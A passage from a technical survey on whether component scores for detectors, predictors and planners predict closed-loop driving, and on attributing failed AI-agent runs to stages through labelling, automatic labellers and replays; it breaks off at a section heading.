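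With only 16 detectors, the small differences in the driving-score column could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.852 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because each type of detector appears twice. The evidence is somewhat stronger for collisions, where the gap between the detection scores and the planner-centric ones is larger.

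Unusually, Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from logs of the drives, so each detector's score covered the scenes it met while helping to steer the car. Scores on a fixed set of recordings, which would contain different scenes, might predict driving less well.

### How both detection findings can hold

The 2023 study measured the distance between two planned paths, whereas PKL compares probabilities over many possible positions, so the study neither tested nor refuted PKL. However, its displacement measures used the same planner that drove the car, an advantage that PKL would normally lack.

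A more important difference is the range of detectors. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, scored all entries to the nuScenes detection challenge with both mAP and PKL. The rank correlation was 0.93 over all entries but only 0.47 over the competitive ones, those with an mAP above 0.45. Any sensible measure ranks an excellent detector above a terrible one, so a sample that includes both will show strong agreement. Schreier and colleagues included half-trained detectors to get more variety, whereas Philion and colleagues' survey used only scenes in which the measures disagreed.

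The two kinds of measure also vary differently with the scene. For Noah, one of the best entries, mAP was 0.48 in scenes with up to 10 objects and 0.67 in scenes with 61 to 70, so it seemed better in heavy traffic. But its PKL worsened from 0.12 to 1.26, because errors matter more to a planner with many road users to avoid. At night, mAP fell but PKL improved, possibly because the roads were emptier. A detector could therefore get a better PKL just by being tested on easier roads, so PKL is only suitable for comparing detectors on the same scenes.

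Schreier and colleagues' other results support part of Philion and colleagues' argument. When they gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, the highest of any measure they tested, but its correlation with the overall driving score fell. Detectors that did well on the weighted measure tended to make the vehicle drive defensively, so it avoided collisions but completed less of the route. The best detector measure therefore depends on how the evaluator defines good driving. The stereo-camera experiment, in which the average score improved while results for distant objects got worse, shows that too much emphasis on nearby objects is also risky.

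### Translating errors into braking and steering

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each detection error. For a phantom object, they calculate the unnecessary loss of speed. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss, as well as the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

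Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second detects a stationary phantom 28 metres ahead. After a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it has 25 metres left to stop, so it has to brake at 10² / (2 × 25), or 2 metres per second squared. If the phantom persists for two seconds and the required braking averages 2 metres per second squared over that time, the car needlessly loses 4 metres per second of speed, whereas a phantom that flickers for a tenth of a second barely slows it.

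The duration of errors can change the ranking of two detectors. On the nuScenes recordings, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused about a third less total speed loss from needless braking. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT's phantoms would have caused less than half as much speed loss as CenterPoint's.

BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, had by far the fewest phantoms on both datasets but missed more cars than AB3DMOT on nuScenes. Measuring phantoms and missed cars separately shows this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how much needless braking to accept for one fewer missed car.

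Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. Errors above the thresholds aren't necessarily dangerous, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes and road boundaries. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to demand critical braking were outside the ego vehicle's path. The researchers recommend using the measures to find errors to examine more closely, not to replace closed-loop tests. They did not compare the measures with driving results, so it is unknown whether effort predicts driving better than average precision does.

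### Prediction accuracy on recordings and in traffic

Ordinary scores for motion prediction have been a much worse guide to driving results. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors in a simulated car. The simplest projected every road user forward at its current speed, and the most complex were neural networks that took account of maps and interactions. The car used either a simple planner, RVO, or a more sophisticated one, DESPOT, which allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. Each combination of predictor and planner drove 50 scenarios in crowded traffic.

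Driving performance was the average of safety, speed and smoothness, each scaled between the best and worst results in the experiment. Average displacement error on recorded data did not correlate significantly with driving performance for either planner. The published differences between coefficients imply a correlation of about zero for RVO and +0.65 for DESPOT. The DESPOT figure would mean that worse predictions went with better driving, but with only eight predictors it could be due to chance.

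The researchers then measured displacement error in the simulator while each predictor was guiding the car. The implied correlations became about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT, so smaller errors now went with better driving. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the change to what they call the dynamics gap. In a recording, other road users react to the original driver. In the simulator, the predictor affects how the car moves, which changes how others respond and therefore what the predictor has to forecast. For example, a cautious car might leave space that another driver enters, a situation a bolder car would not face.

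This explanation is plausible, but researchers have to run the closed-loop test to obtain the new measure, so it doesn't save any time. The influence may also run in the opposite direction, because a car that drives erratically could make the traffic around it harder to predict. With eight predictors, the implied −0.51 for DESPOT isn't clearly different from zero.

Computing time accounted for part of the remaining difference. With DESPOT and the simulator running at normal speed, the constant-speed predictor scored 0.753 for driving, while HiVT, one of the neural networks, scored 0.616. HiVT needed 24 milliseconds for a prediction, and the constant-speed predictor needed 1 millisecond. When the researchers slowed the simulator so that the planner had 30 times as long, the scores were 0.761 and 0.753. Tests on recordings usually don't measure the effect of this delay because the recording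 doesn't advance while the predictor is calculating.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring What Matters* that accuracy is also the wrong goal in some situations. A planner needs one accurate forecast on a quiet motorway, but at a busy junction it needs forecasts that cover an approaching car turning left, turning right or going straight on, since it might do any of these. Their score therefore combines accuracy with diversity, the spread of the predicted paths. A neural network estimates the probability that a scene is critical, and the score gives diversity more weight as that probability rises.

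One test of the combined score used a single planner on 9,059 recorded scenarios. For three neural predictors, driving tended to be worse in scenarios where their predictions were more accurate (correlations of −0.34 to −0.40). The combined score correlated with driving performance in the desired direction (0.18 to 0.27), but explained only 3% to 7% of the variation.

These correlations are calculated across scenarios rather than across predictors. A single predictor may have small errors in a traffic jam, where nobody moves far, and large ones on an open road, where the car can drive fast and smoothly. That alone could produce a negative correlation between accuracy and driving performance, even if replacing the predictor with a more accurate one would always help. Da and colleagues want their score to help engineers choose a predictor. To show that it does, they would need to compare average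 scores with average driving performance across many predictors, but their table contains only three.

### Planners that copy humans and planners that drive

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can favour opposite kinds of planner. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested several planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's path over the next eight seconds matches the human driver's. Its closed-loop score puts the planner in control for 15 seconds and combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with rules. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The planners receive perfect information about other road users.

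| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learned correction) | 84 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a set of rules, more than 20 years old, for following the vehicle ahead. It had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every learned planner. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent movement, and no information about other road users. In one example, IDM chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open followed the human's lane at first, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

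Among the first six planners in the table, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.8. Adding PDM-Hybrid weakens it to about −0.4. This planner uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and a learned correction after that. The correction doubles the open-loop score, which evidently rewards long-range imitation, but it doesn't affect the driving because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds.

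The closed-loop score has its own biases. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, notes that the simulated traffic also follows IDM, so the benchmark may favour the IDM planner. This doesn't seem to explain IDM's lead here, because it scored 76 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 77 when they followed IDM. PDM-Closed probably had a greater advantage because it chooses between possible paths with a scoring rule that closely resembles the benchmark's.

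### Rules instead of displacement

Newer open-loop tests use rules instead of measuring the distance from a human's path. In NAVSIM, a planner proposes a four-second path in a recorded scene, and software checks what would happen if the car followed it while everyone else moved as recorded. The score for a path is

collision × road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where each term is between 0 and 1. A path that passes every check but makes only 80% of the desired progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or about 0.92. If it also causes a serious collision, the first term is 0 and so is the score.

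*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive scores each route by taking the percentage completed and multiplying it by a penalty factor for each infraction, so a car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle once scores 60. The researchers found eight driving systems with complete results on both.

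| System | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | NAVSIM collision avoidance | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
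| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the overall NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90. Of the four individual measures that varied enough to compare, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83) and collision avoidance had the lowest (0.45). All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which left little variation to explain differences in their driving, so the low correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

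For comparison, Wang and colleagues correlated displacement error with driving scores for seven systems. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but their printed figures give about −0.14. Without TCP, which had both the largest error and the lowest driving score, the correlation would be +0.37, meaning that larger errors went with better driving. With so few systems, none of these values can be distinguished from zero. The conclusion that displacement error is an unreliable guide to driving performance still holds after the correction.

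SafeDrive is the clearest exception to the NAVSIM correlation, falling from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. But by their own description, the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct it from the driving score. SafeDrive also had the third-best progress score on NAVSIM, ahead of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both overtook it on Bench2Drive. It might have handled traffic that reacts to its driving badly, or its small errors might have built up over a longer drive, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

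Without SafeDrive, the exception, the correlation between collision avoidance and driving results rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. Staying on the road also becomes a slightly better predictor than progress, with correlations of about 0.93 and 0.89. The claim that progress is the best single predictor therefore depends on one system. The correlation of 0.90 for the overall score is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

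The eight systems also differ in their sensors, neural network size and training data, and their scores come from several papers. Wang and colleagues tried to match the configurations but acknowledge that some differences may remain. Most of the driving scores probably come from single runs, and repeating a run can change the score by about five points. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, and may leave out one on which their system did badly. The strong correlation is still plausible, because NAVSIM checks many of the same things as Bench2Drive, including collisions and progress, and so should predict driving better than displacement does.

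### One design at different sizes

The relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores looks much more regular when the systems share a design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo trained models of many sizes on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. The models use five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds of motion for the car and the road users around it. Their training loss is high when they give a low probability to what happened next.

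As the researchers used more computing power for training, both the loss and the failures in closed-loop simulation fell along smooth curves called power laws. According to Wang and colleagues, the failures follow the curve aCᵇ + K, where C is the computing power, b is negative and K is a floor that more computing power cannot lower. If b were −0.15, for instance, each doubling of computing power would remove about 10% of the failures above the floor.

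The finding by Baniodeh and colleagues is consistent with the nuPlan results. A larger version of the same model, trained on more data, is likely to get better at both imitating humans and controlling the car. IDM and PDM-Open, in contrast, work in different ways, and each does one of these well and the other badly. Baniodeh and colleagues studied only one family of models, so a Waymo engineer could use the loss to decide whether a larger model is worth training, but not whether a different design would drive better.

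### When a component score is good enough

A component score is most useful when the systems being compared have very different scores. In 16 of the 28 pairs of systems in the NAVSIM comparison, the NAVSIM scores differ by more than three points, and the higher-scoring system also drove better in all 16. In three of the other 12 pairs, including the pair at the top of the table, the higher-scoring system drove worse. An engineer could reasonably use NAVSIM to reduce 20 candidates to five, and then choose among the five with a closed-loop test.

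The evidence is also stronger when the rest of the car stays the same. Even then, a correlation found with one planner may not hold for another. Schreier and colleagues used only PlanT, and in the prediction study the same errors on recorded data correlated differently with driving results for RVO and DESPOT. A team that replaces its planner should therefore repeat the comparison before relying on the old detection score again.

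Scores from situations that the system itself gets into seem more informative than scores from someone else's recordings. They are harder to collect, but a team that already runs closed-loop tests can save the logs and score each component on them. Comparing these scores with the team's usual benchmark would at least show whether both rank the components in the same order. The team should also include computing time, because a slow predictor can lose its advantage on the road.

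Finally, a component score can stop predicting driving results once engineers optimise for it. PDM-Hybrid's learned correction is a harmless example, because its developers added it to raise the open-loop score they needed to win a competition and knew that the correction wouldn't improve the driving. A team without a closed-loop test might have mistaken the higher score for better driving.

The driving scores in these studies are themselves proxies for safety on real roads. In nuPlan, replaying the human driver's own path scored 80 with reacting traffic, compared with 92 for PDM-Closed. This gap doesn't show that PDM-Closed drives more safely than a human, because the replayed car couldn't respond when the simulated traffic departed from the recording. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. Hydra-NeXt's driving score on the Bench2Drive routes was 65.9 under one protocol and 73.9 under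 another that doesn't deduct points for slow driving. Some of the simulated cars also received information that a real car would have to work out from its sensors, such as the state of traffic lights or the exact positions of other vehicles. Crash statistics from public roads avoid these problems, but engineers can collect them only after the car is in traffic.

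## Labelling failed runs by stage

Comparing scores across many systems can show that a car drives better with one detector than with another, but not why a particular car left the road. To find that out, engineers usually read the record of the run. By doing this for many failed runs, they can count how many failures began in perception, reasoning or action. Developers often use these counts to decide what to improve next.

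### From a failed run to a percentage

The engineer needs a record of what each component received and produced. In each failed run, they look for the source error, the earliest error that contributed to the failure, and assign it to a stage. Researchers call this failure attribution. Errors that the system corrected don't count, so if the warehouse robot misreads an address, corrects it from a second photograph and then drops the parcel, the source error is the drop.

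The error that causes a failure can occur many steps before the failure becomes visible. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on a reimbursement form. At step 26 it misread a grade of B as an A. At step 75 it therefore applied a 100% allowance instead of 80%, and at step 83 it entered an amount that was too high. Someone who looked only at step 83 might have blamed the agent's arithmetic.

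The choice of rule can change the result completely. Suppose the robot's shelf chooser has a list of all real addresses and is supposed to request a second photograph when an address isn't on it. One day the robot misplaces 100 parcels:

| What happened | Parcels | Stage at fault if the earliest error counts | Stage at fault if the missed check counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader produced an address that doesn't exist, and the chooser accepted it | 40 | Perception | Reasoning |
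| The reader produced a different real address | 15 | Perception | Perception |
| The chooser picked the wrong shelf for a correct address | 30 | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| The arm dropped the parcel | 15 | Action | Action |

An engineer who blames the earliest error will report that 55% of failures come from perception and 30% from reasoning. One who blames the missed check will report 15% from perception and 70% from reasoning. Both reports are correct. A perfect label reader would have saved up to 55 parcels and a perfect shelf chooser up to 70, with 40 parcels counted in both figures. The engineers would do better to compare the work needed to improve the reader with the work needed to get the address check working, which may be a few lines of code.

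Labelling each failed run by its earliest error tends to assign failures to perception, because perception comes first. This tendency is weaker when the pipeline runs in a loop, since a bad movement in one round can cause a perception error in the next.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a failed run on the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. They don't consider failure inevitable while a later component still has the job of catching the mistake, so if one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later, they blame the verifier.

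Taken literally, "inevitable" is a strict condition. An agent that has spent 20 steps on the wrong website could still find the right one, so its failure might not be inevitable until it submits an answer or runs out of time. In practice, annotators have to judge when another component should have intervened. This is easiest when the design assigns checking to a particular component. When a single model does everything, it must also check its own work, so nearly every failure includes a check that it missed.

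### Studies that name different stages

*Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, October 2025) presents a system that answers questions about a scene from several photographs, such as which side of a room a table is on if the door faces north. Its perception agent writes short programs that call vision software to reconstruct the scene in 3D, locate objects and estimate which way they face. Its reasoning agent discards irrelevant facts, requests missing ones and answers the question. Both agents run on GPT-4o. The system correctly answered 49.5% of the questions on one benchmark.

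The researchers read half of the failures and labelled each with its primary cause. They attributed 55.9% to the perception agent, most often because it had failed to find or outline the right object, and 31.7% to the reasoning agent. The other 12.3% had causes such as ambiguous questions. In about 6% of failures, the reasoning agent kept requesting information that the perception agent couldn't provide, until a limit forced it to answer. Guo and colleagues discuss these cases under reasoning, but one could equally attribute them to the perception agent, since it didn't supply the information.

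*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger share of perception errors in newer models. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question six times without tools, and 5,552 of their 58,752 answers were wrong. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception.

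In *Pistis Technical Report*, ByteDance's Pistis team (2026) reached a different conclusion about its own model, Pistis-Agentic, which can search the web and run code. After reading failed runs, the team judged that basic perception was "often adequate" and that the main weakness was how the model interpreted the task, gathered evidence and used that evidence in its answer. In one case, the model had to say when NASA cancelled a lunar rover shown in a picture. It recognised the rover but made up a date instead of using its search tool. The team presents six such cases and leaves counting to future work, so its conclusion describes patterns in selected failures, not the share of failures that arise at each stage.

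Zhao and colleagues found that most source errors occurred in reasoning and action. They collected 270 failed runs, of which 163 came from simulated robots doing household tasks and 107 from agents operating a computer. The typical robot run had 11 steps and the typical computer run 167. Two annotators labelled each run independently, a model reviewed their labels against the record, and the annotators then agreed on a final version. They chose from six stages:

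- observation, or taking in what is visible
- representation, or turning it into a description
- internal state, or remembering and updating information
- reasoning
- action
- verification, or checking progress and deciding when to stop

They also chose one of nine mechanisms, such as misinterpreting a value or assigning a correct value to the wrong object. The misread grade on the reimbursement form was a misinterpretation at the representation stage.

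Chen and colleagues attributed 220 failed runs by three agent systems to components instead of stages. About half of the failures came from components that browse the web, edit files or carry out other concrete operations, and 18% to 29% came from planners and coordinators.

| Study | Task | Models or systems | Labeller and rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Spatial questions about several photographs | Two agents running on GPT-4o | Researchers, primary cause | 55.9% perception, 31.7% reasoning, 12.3% other |
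| Kelly and colleagues | Easy questions, 58% with images | 18 models | Claude Fable 5.2, type of error | 73% visual perception |
| Pistis team | Visual reasoning, tool use and search | Pistis-Agentic | Researchers, selected cases | Perception often adequate, reasoning weak |
| Zhao and colleagues | Household and computer tasks | Agents not named | Two annotators, earliest error that contributed | Mostly reasoning and action |
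| Chen and colleagues | Web research and programming | Captain-Agent, Magentic-One, SWE-Agent | Three annotators, point where failure became inevitable | About half in components that act on the outside world |

### Why the studies differ

The tasks explain part of the disagreement. Models that only answer questions about pictures can't make action errors, whereas an agent that operates a computer for 167 steps must choose and carry out an action at nearly every one. Humanity's First Exam also tests one simple ability at a time, so its picture questions leave little room for reasoning errors.

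Perception's 73% share of the errors also depends on the mix of questions. Visual errors can occur only in the 316 questions with images, and about 12% of the 34,128 answers to those questions were wrong for visual reasons. Even if all the other errors had come from the 228 text questions, only about 6% of the answers to those would have been wrong. Perception was therefore the models' weakest area among those the benchmark tests. But with twice as many text questions, perception's share could have dropped to 57% without any change in the models.

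The share of errors that are perception errors also depends on the model, and it isn't necessarily smaller for newer models. Suppose an old model makes 50 perception errors and 50 reasoning errors, and its successor makes 30 and 5. Perception's share rises from 50% to 86% even though the new model makes fewer perception errors. Something like this may have happened with the models in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, which supports their diagnosis without relying on the labels.

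Direct tests of perception also show that it is still a weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 visual questions in each of three attempts, including 62% of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model in colour perception. These results don't show how often poor perception makes an agent fail at a longer task.

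The labelling rules can be just as important. In another of the Pistis cases, the model was asked how many objects in a bar chart were preferred by more than 90% of people in at least one category. The correct answer was none. The model judged three bars to be just over 90%, ran a program that only printed the number 3, and treated the output as confirmation. The Pistis team blames the model for using the tool to confirm a guess instead of measuring the bars. Under the earliest-error rule, this would be a perception failure, because the model misjudged the height of the bars before it wrote any code.

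Humanity's First Exam contains questions with the same ambiguity. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A wrong colour could mean that the model misjudged the colour of the right letter or picked the second letter instead of the third.

The number of categories also affects which stage has the most failures. Zhao and colleagues separate observation and representation, which other researchers might combine under perception. If 36% of failures were misperceptions split equally between those two stages and 30% were reasoning errors, reasoning would be the largest category in a six-stage scheme, while perception would be the largest in a three-stage scheme. Their results may therefore conflict less with the other studies than they seem to.

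Even in a system with separate components, failures labelled as perception can involve more than seeing. Guo and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model in one agent at a time. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points with the smaller model in the perception agent and by 5.3 points with it in the reasoning agent. This fits their labels, which also put perception first. However, they attribute the larger drop to the perception agent's need to write precise code, and a better camera or detector would not help with that.

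The tasks probably account for most of the gap between the 73% in Humanity's First Exam and the emphasis on reasoning and action in Fine-MFA, because single answers can't contain action errors under any labelling rule. The difference between the spatial-reasoning system and Pistis could come largely from the labelling rules. Labelling the same runs under several rules would help to show how much the rules affect the results. Until someone does this, a developer has little reason to assume that a percentage from one kind of task applies to another.

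### Agreement between annotators

If two experts label the same failed run and name different steps, at least one of them is wrong or the rule allows more than one answer. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, with 0 for chance agreement. In the first round of labelling, before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. If two annotators choosing at random would name the same step in 5% of runs, an alpha of 0.64 means that the actual annotators agreed on the step in about two thirds of runs. All three had built and debugged such systems, and they could see the complete record.

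It isn't clear how many runs these figures cover. The paper describes dividing the runs evenly among the annotators, but alpha requires at least two people to label the same run. The annotators later discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed on every label. Their agreement may mean the labels are right, or it may only reflect a shared convention. Agreement also rose in the bug-labelling study by Li and colleagues, doubling after the two labellers discussed their differences.

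Zhao and colleagues report no agreement figure for their two annotators. In their procedure, a model also reviews the labels before the annotators discuss them. The review may catch oversights in a record of 167 steps, but it could also draw both annotators towards the model's output, which would make the final labels easier for other models to match.

Discussion can resolve disagreements that come from carelessness. But in runs like the 40 parcels with non-existent addresses, one annotator attributes the failure to the reader and another to the chooser, both with good reason. Forcing them to agree discards information that an engineer could use. Annotators could instead judge attribution from several perspectives, for instance by recording the earliest error, the last missed check and the easiest repair separately. An automatic labeller could then be scored on each.

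If evaluators accept any of several steps as correct, they should report the accuracy of random guessing. In a run of 20 steps, a random guess is right 5% of the time when one step counts as correct and 15% when three do.

### Automatic labellers

Experts need a lot of time to read hundreds of long runs, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Who&When (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark for this task, contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents. According to Chen and colleagues, labellers in that study named the responsible agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of runs but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. A successor, Who&When Pro (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of task and input.

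Chen and colleagues objected that Who&When records only what each agent produced. A labeller who can't see an agent's instructions and the messages it received often can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or acted sensibly on bad information. They judged that developers couldn't use such records to reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

The TraceElephant benchmark includes the inputs, the instructions and a description of the system. The table shows how well GPT-4o labelled failed runs when it could look up individual steps.

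| What the labeller received | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record, without the task's correct answer | 59% | 26% |
| Complete record and the correct answer | 66% | 30% |
| The same, plus reruns of a few steps | 67% | 33% |

The labeller given only the outputs did about as well as the ones in Who&When, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better records. A team that wants to diagnose failures later should therefore save every component's inputs as well as its outputs.

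The component figures are less impressive than they look. A labeller that always blamed the component that browses the web or edits files might be right in nearly half of runs. When GPT-4o named the right component, it pointed to the wrong step more than half the time. Its labels may be good enough for counting failures by component, but an engineer who opened the record at the suggested step would often find nothing wrong there.

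Early errors are especially hard to find. For Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several specialists, the labellers found the faulty step in 8% of runs when it was in the first third, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until the agents have followed it for many steps, whereas a late error often produces an error message or an obvious contradiction. If labellers tend to blame a later step when they miss an early one, automatic counts will undercount planning errors.

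Zhao and colleagues found that models newer than GPT-4o still struggle. They tested five models, each alone and with two harnesses (software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex harness did best overall, scoring 39.26 out of 100 for locating the source error, 35.56 for classifying it and 75.71 for citing evidence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the same harness did slightly better at locating the source, with 41.10.

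These scores aren't percentages of correct answers, because near misses earn partial credit. The score for locating an error is

100 × max(overlap, w / 2^(d+1))

Overlap is the number of steps that appear in both the labeller's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. The variable d is the average distance between the two answers' endpoints, and w is the length of the shorter answer divided by the length of the longer one. If the source error is at step 10, a labeller scores 100 for answering "step 10", 50 for "steps 10 to 11" and 25 for "step 11". An average of 39 could therefore come from a few exact answers and many near misses.

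For classification, a labeller gets 25 points for the right stage, 50 for the right mechanism and another 25 for getting both right. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right stage in 53% of runs, the right mechanism in 33% and both in 23%. Since most source errors fell into two of the six stages, a labeller might come close to 53% on stage by favouring those two.

Zhao and colleagues also retested GPT-5.6 Sol with all images removed from the records. It named the right stage in 55% of runs, slightly more often than with the images. In the 145 runs where a correct diagnosis required visual evidence, its accuracy fell from 53% to 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently based most of its choices on the text of the record. Developers should therefore be careful with automatic counts of perception errors, since the text may contain only the agent's interpretation of the images. Claude Fable 5.2 had an easier task in Humanity's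 First Exam, where each failure was a single wrong answer to a question with a known solution.

The high score for evidence can give a false impression of reliability, because a labeller can quote the record accurately and support its account with real screenshots while blaming the wrong step. GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts of how errors spread had the same weakness. A judge model found that the links Sol described were well supported by the record (84.92 out of 100), but they rarely matched the links that the annotators had identified (2.91 out of 100). Some of the mismatch may come from the strict scoring, which requires the same steps and stages at both ends of a link, but a convincing explanation is still weak evidence that the labeller has found the right source.

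### Correct diagnoses and recovery

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a more detailed diagnosis helps an agent recover. They restored each of the 270 failed runs to just before the source error and let five models continue from there. In one condition, the model received a coarse but correct diagnosis, which gave the location, stage and mechanism of the error. In the other, it also received the supporting evidence and a description of the error's consequences.

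The models completed 30.89% of the tasks with the coarse diagnosis and 31.93% with the detailed one, a gain of 1.04 percentage points. Of 1,350 pairs of attempts, 92 succeeded only with the detailed diagnosis and 78 only with the coarse one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the detailed diagnosis, the completion rate was 2.48 points higher in runs where the diagnosis required visual evidence and 0.64 points lower in the others. The 95% interval for each of these differences includes zero.

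Adding only the evidence worked about as well as adding the evidence and the account of consequences. In the runs that required visual evidence, the models completed 35.45% of the tasks with the evidence alone and 35.31% with the full diagnosis. If the small gain is real, it probably comes from showing the agent what it had overlooked.

Both groups received a correct diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show that diagnoses are useless. No group continued without one, and some agents would presumably have succeeded on a second attempt with no help, so the value of the coarse diagnosis is unknown. The models also had information they wouldn't have in normal use, because people had identified the source error and some of the evidence came from later in the failed run.

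Still, about two thirds of the attempts failed even though the agent had been told which error to avoid. In one household task, the agent was supposed to move a plum but had chosen a plate. GPT-5.6 Luna was given this diagnosis but still moved the plate, then stopped. In another task, the agent had kept trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. Qwen3.5-27B used the diagnosis to find the can on another table, but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. The original label covered only the failed attempts to pick up the can, because the first run never reached the step of putting it down.

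## Replaying a failed run to find its cause

A failure label is a hypothesis about how the run would have gone without the error. An engineer who writes that a run failed because the agent misread a grade at step 26 is predicting that the run would have succeeded if the agent had read the grade correctly. The engineer can't confirm this from the record of the run, but can test it with a replay. Zhao and colleagues came close to such a test when they restarted failed runs from just before the labelled error, but they had no comparison group that continued without a diagnosis.

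### From a label to a test

A replay that tests a label has five steps:

1. Restore the system and its surroundings to their state just before the suspected error.
2. Correct the suspected output, or have the system produce it again.
3. Let the system continue by itself until it finishes.
4. Repeat this many times, and run the same number of continuations from the same point with the original output left in place.
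5. Compare the two success rates.

The third step is necessary because, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out, editing the record alone can't show whether an agent would have passed an error on or recovered from it. In the second step, correcting an output tests whether the right output would have made the run succeed, while producing it again tests whether the error happened by chance. If a label reader always misreads a certain typeface, running it again will produce the same error, even if that error caused the run to fail.

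Suppose the warehouse robot misreads an address and misplaces the parcel. An engineer restores the run, types in the correct address, and the parcel reaches the right shelf. But the robot sometimes notices the mistake later, so it would also succeed in 30% of reruns with the misread address. A useless correction would therefore appear to work 30% of the time. If the engineer initially thought the correction was equally likely to do nothing or to raise the success rate to 80%, one successful replay increases the probability that it helps from 50% to only 73%. An engineer who tries useless corrections at five different steps, with one replay each, has an 83% chance of at least one success.

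More replays solve this problem. If the correction raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, ten replays with the correction would typically produce 8 successes, and ten without it would produce 3. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With 20 replays of each, the typical result would be 16 successes against 6, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement would still run from about 23 to 77 percentage points. *VERSE* (2026), a system that improves the software around coding agents, accepts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. At a 30% baseline, this would reduce the chance of accepting a useless repair from 30% to 9%.

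### How often unchanged reruns succeed

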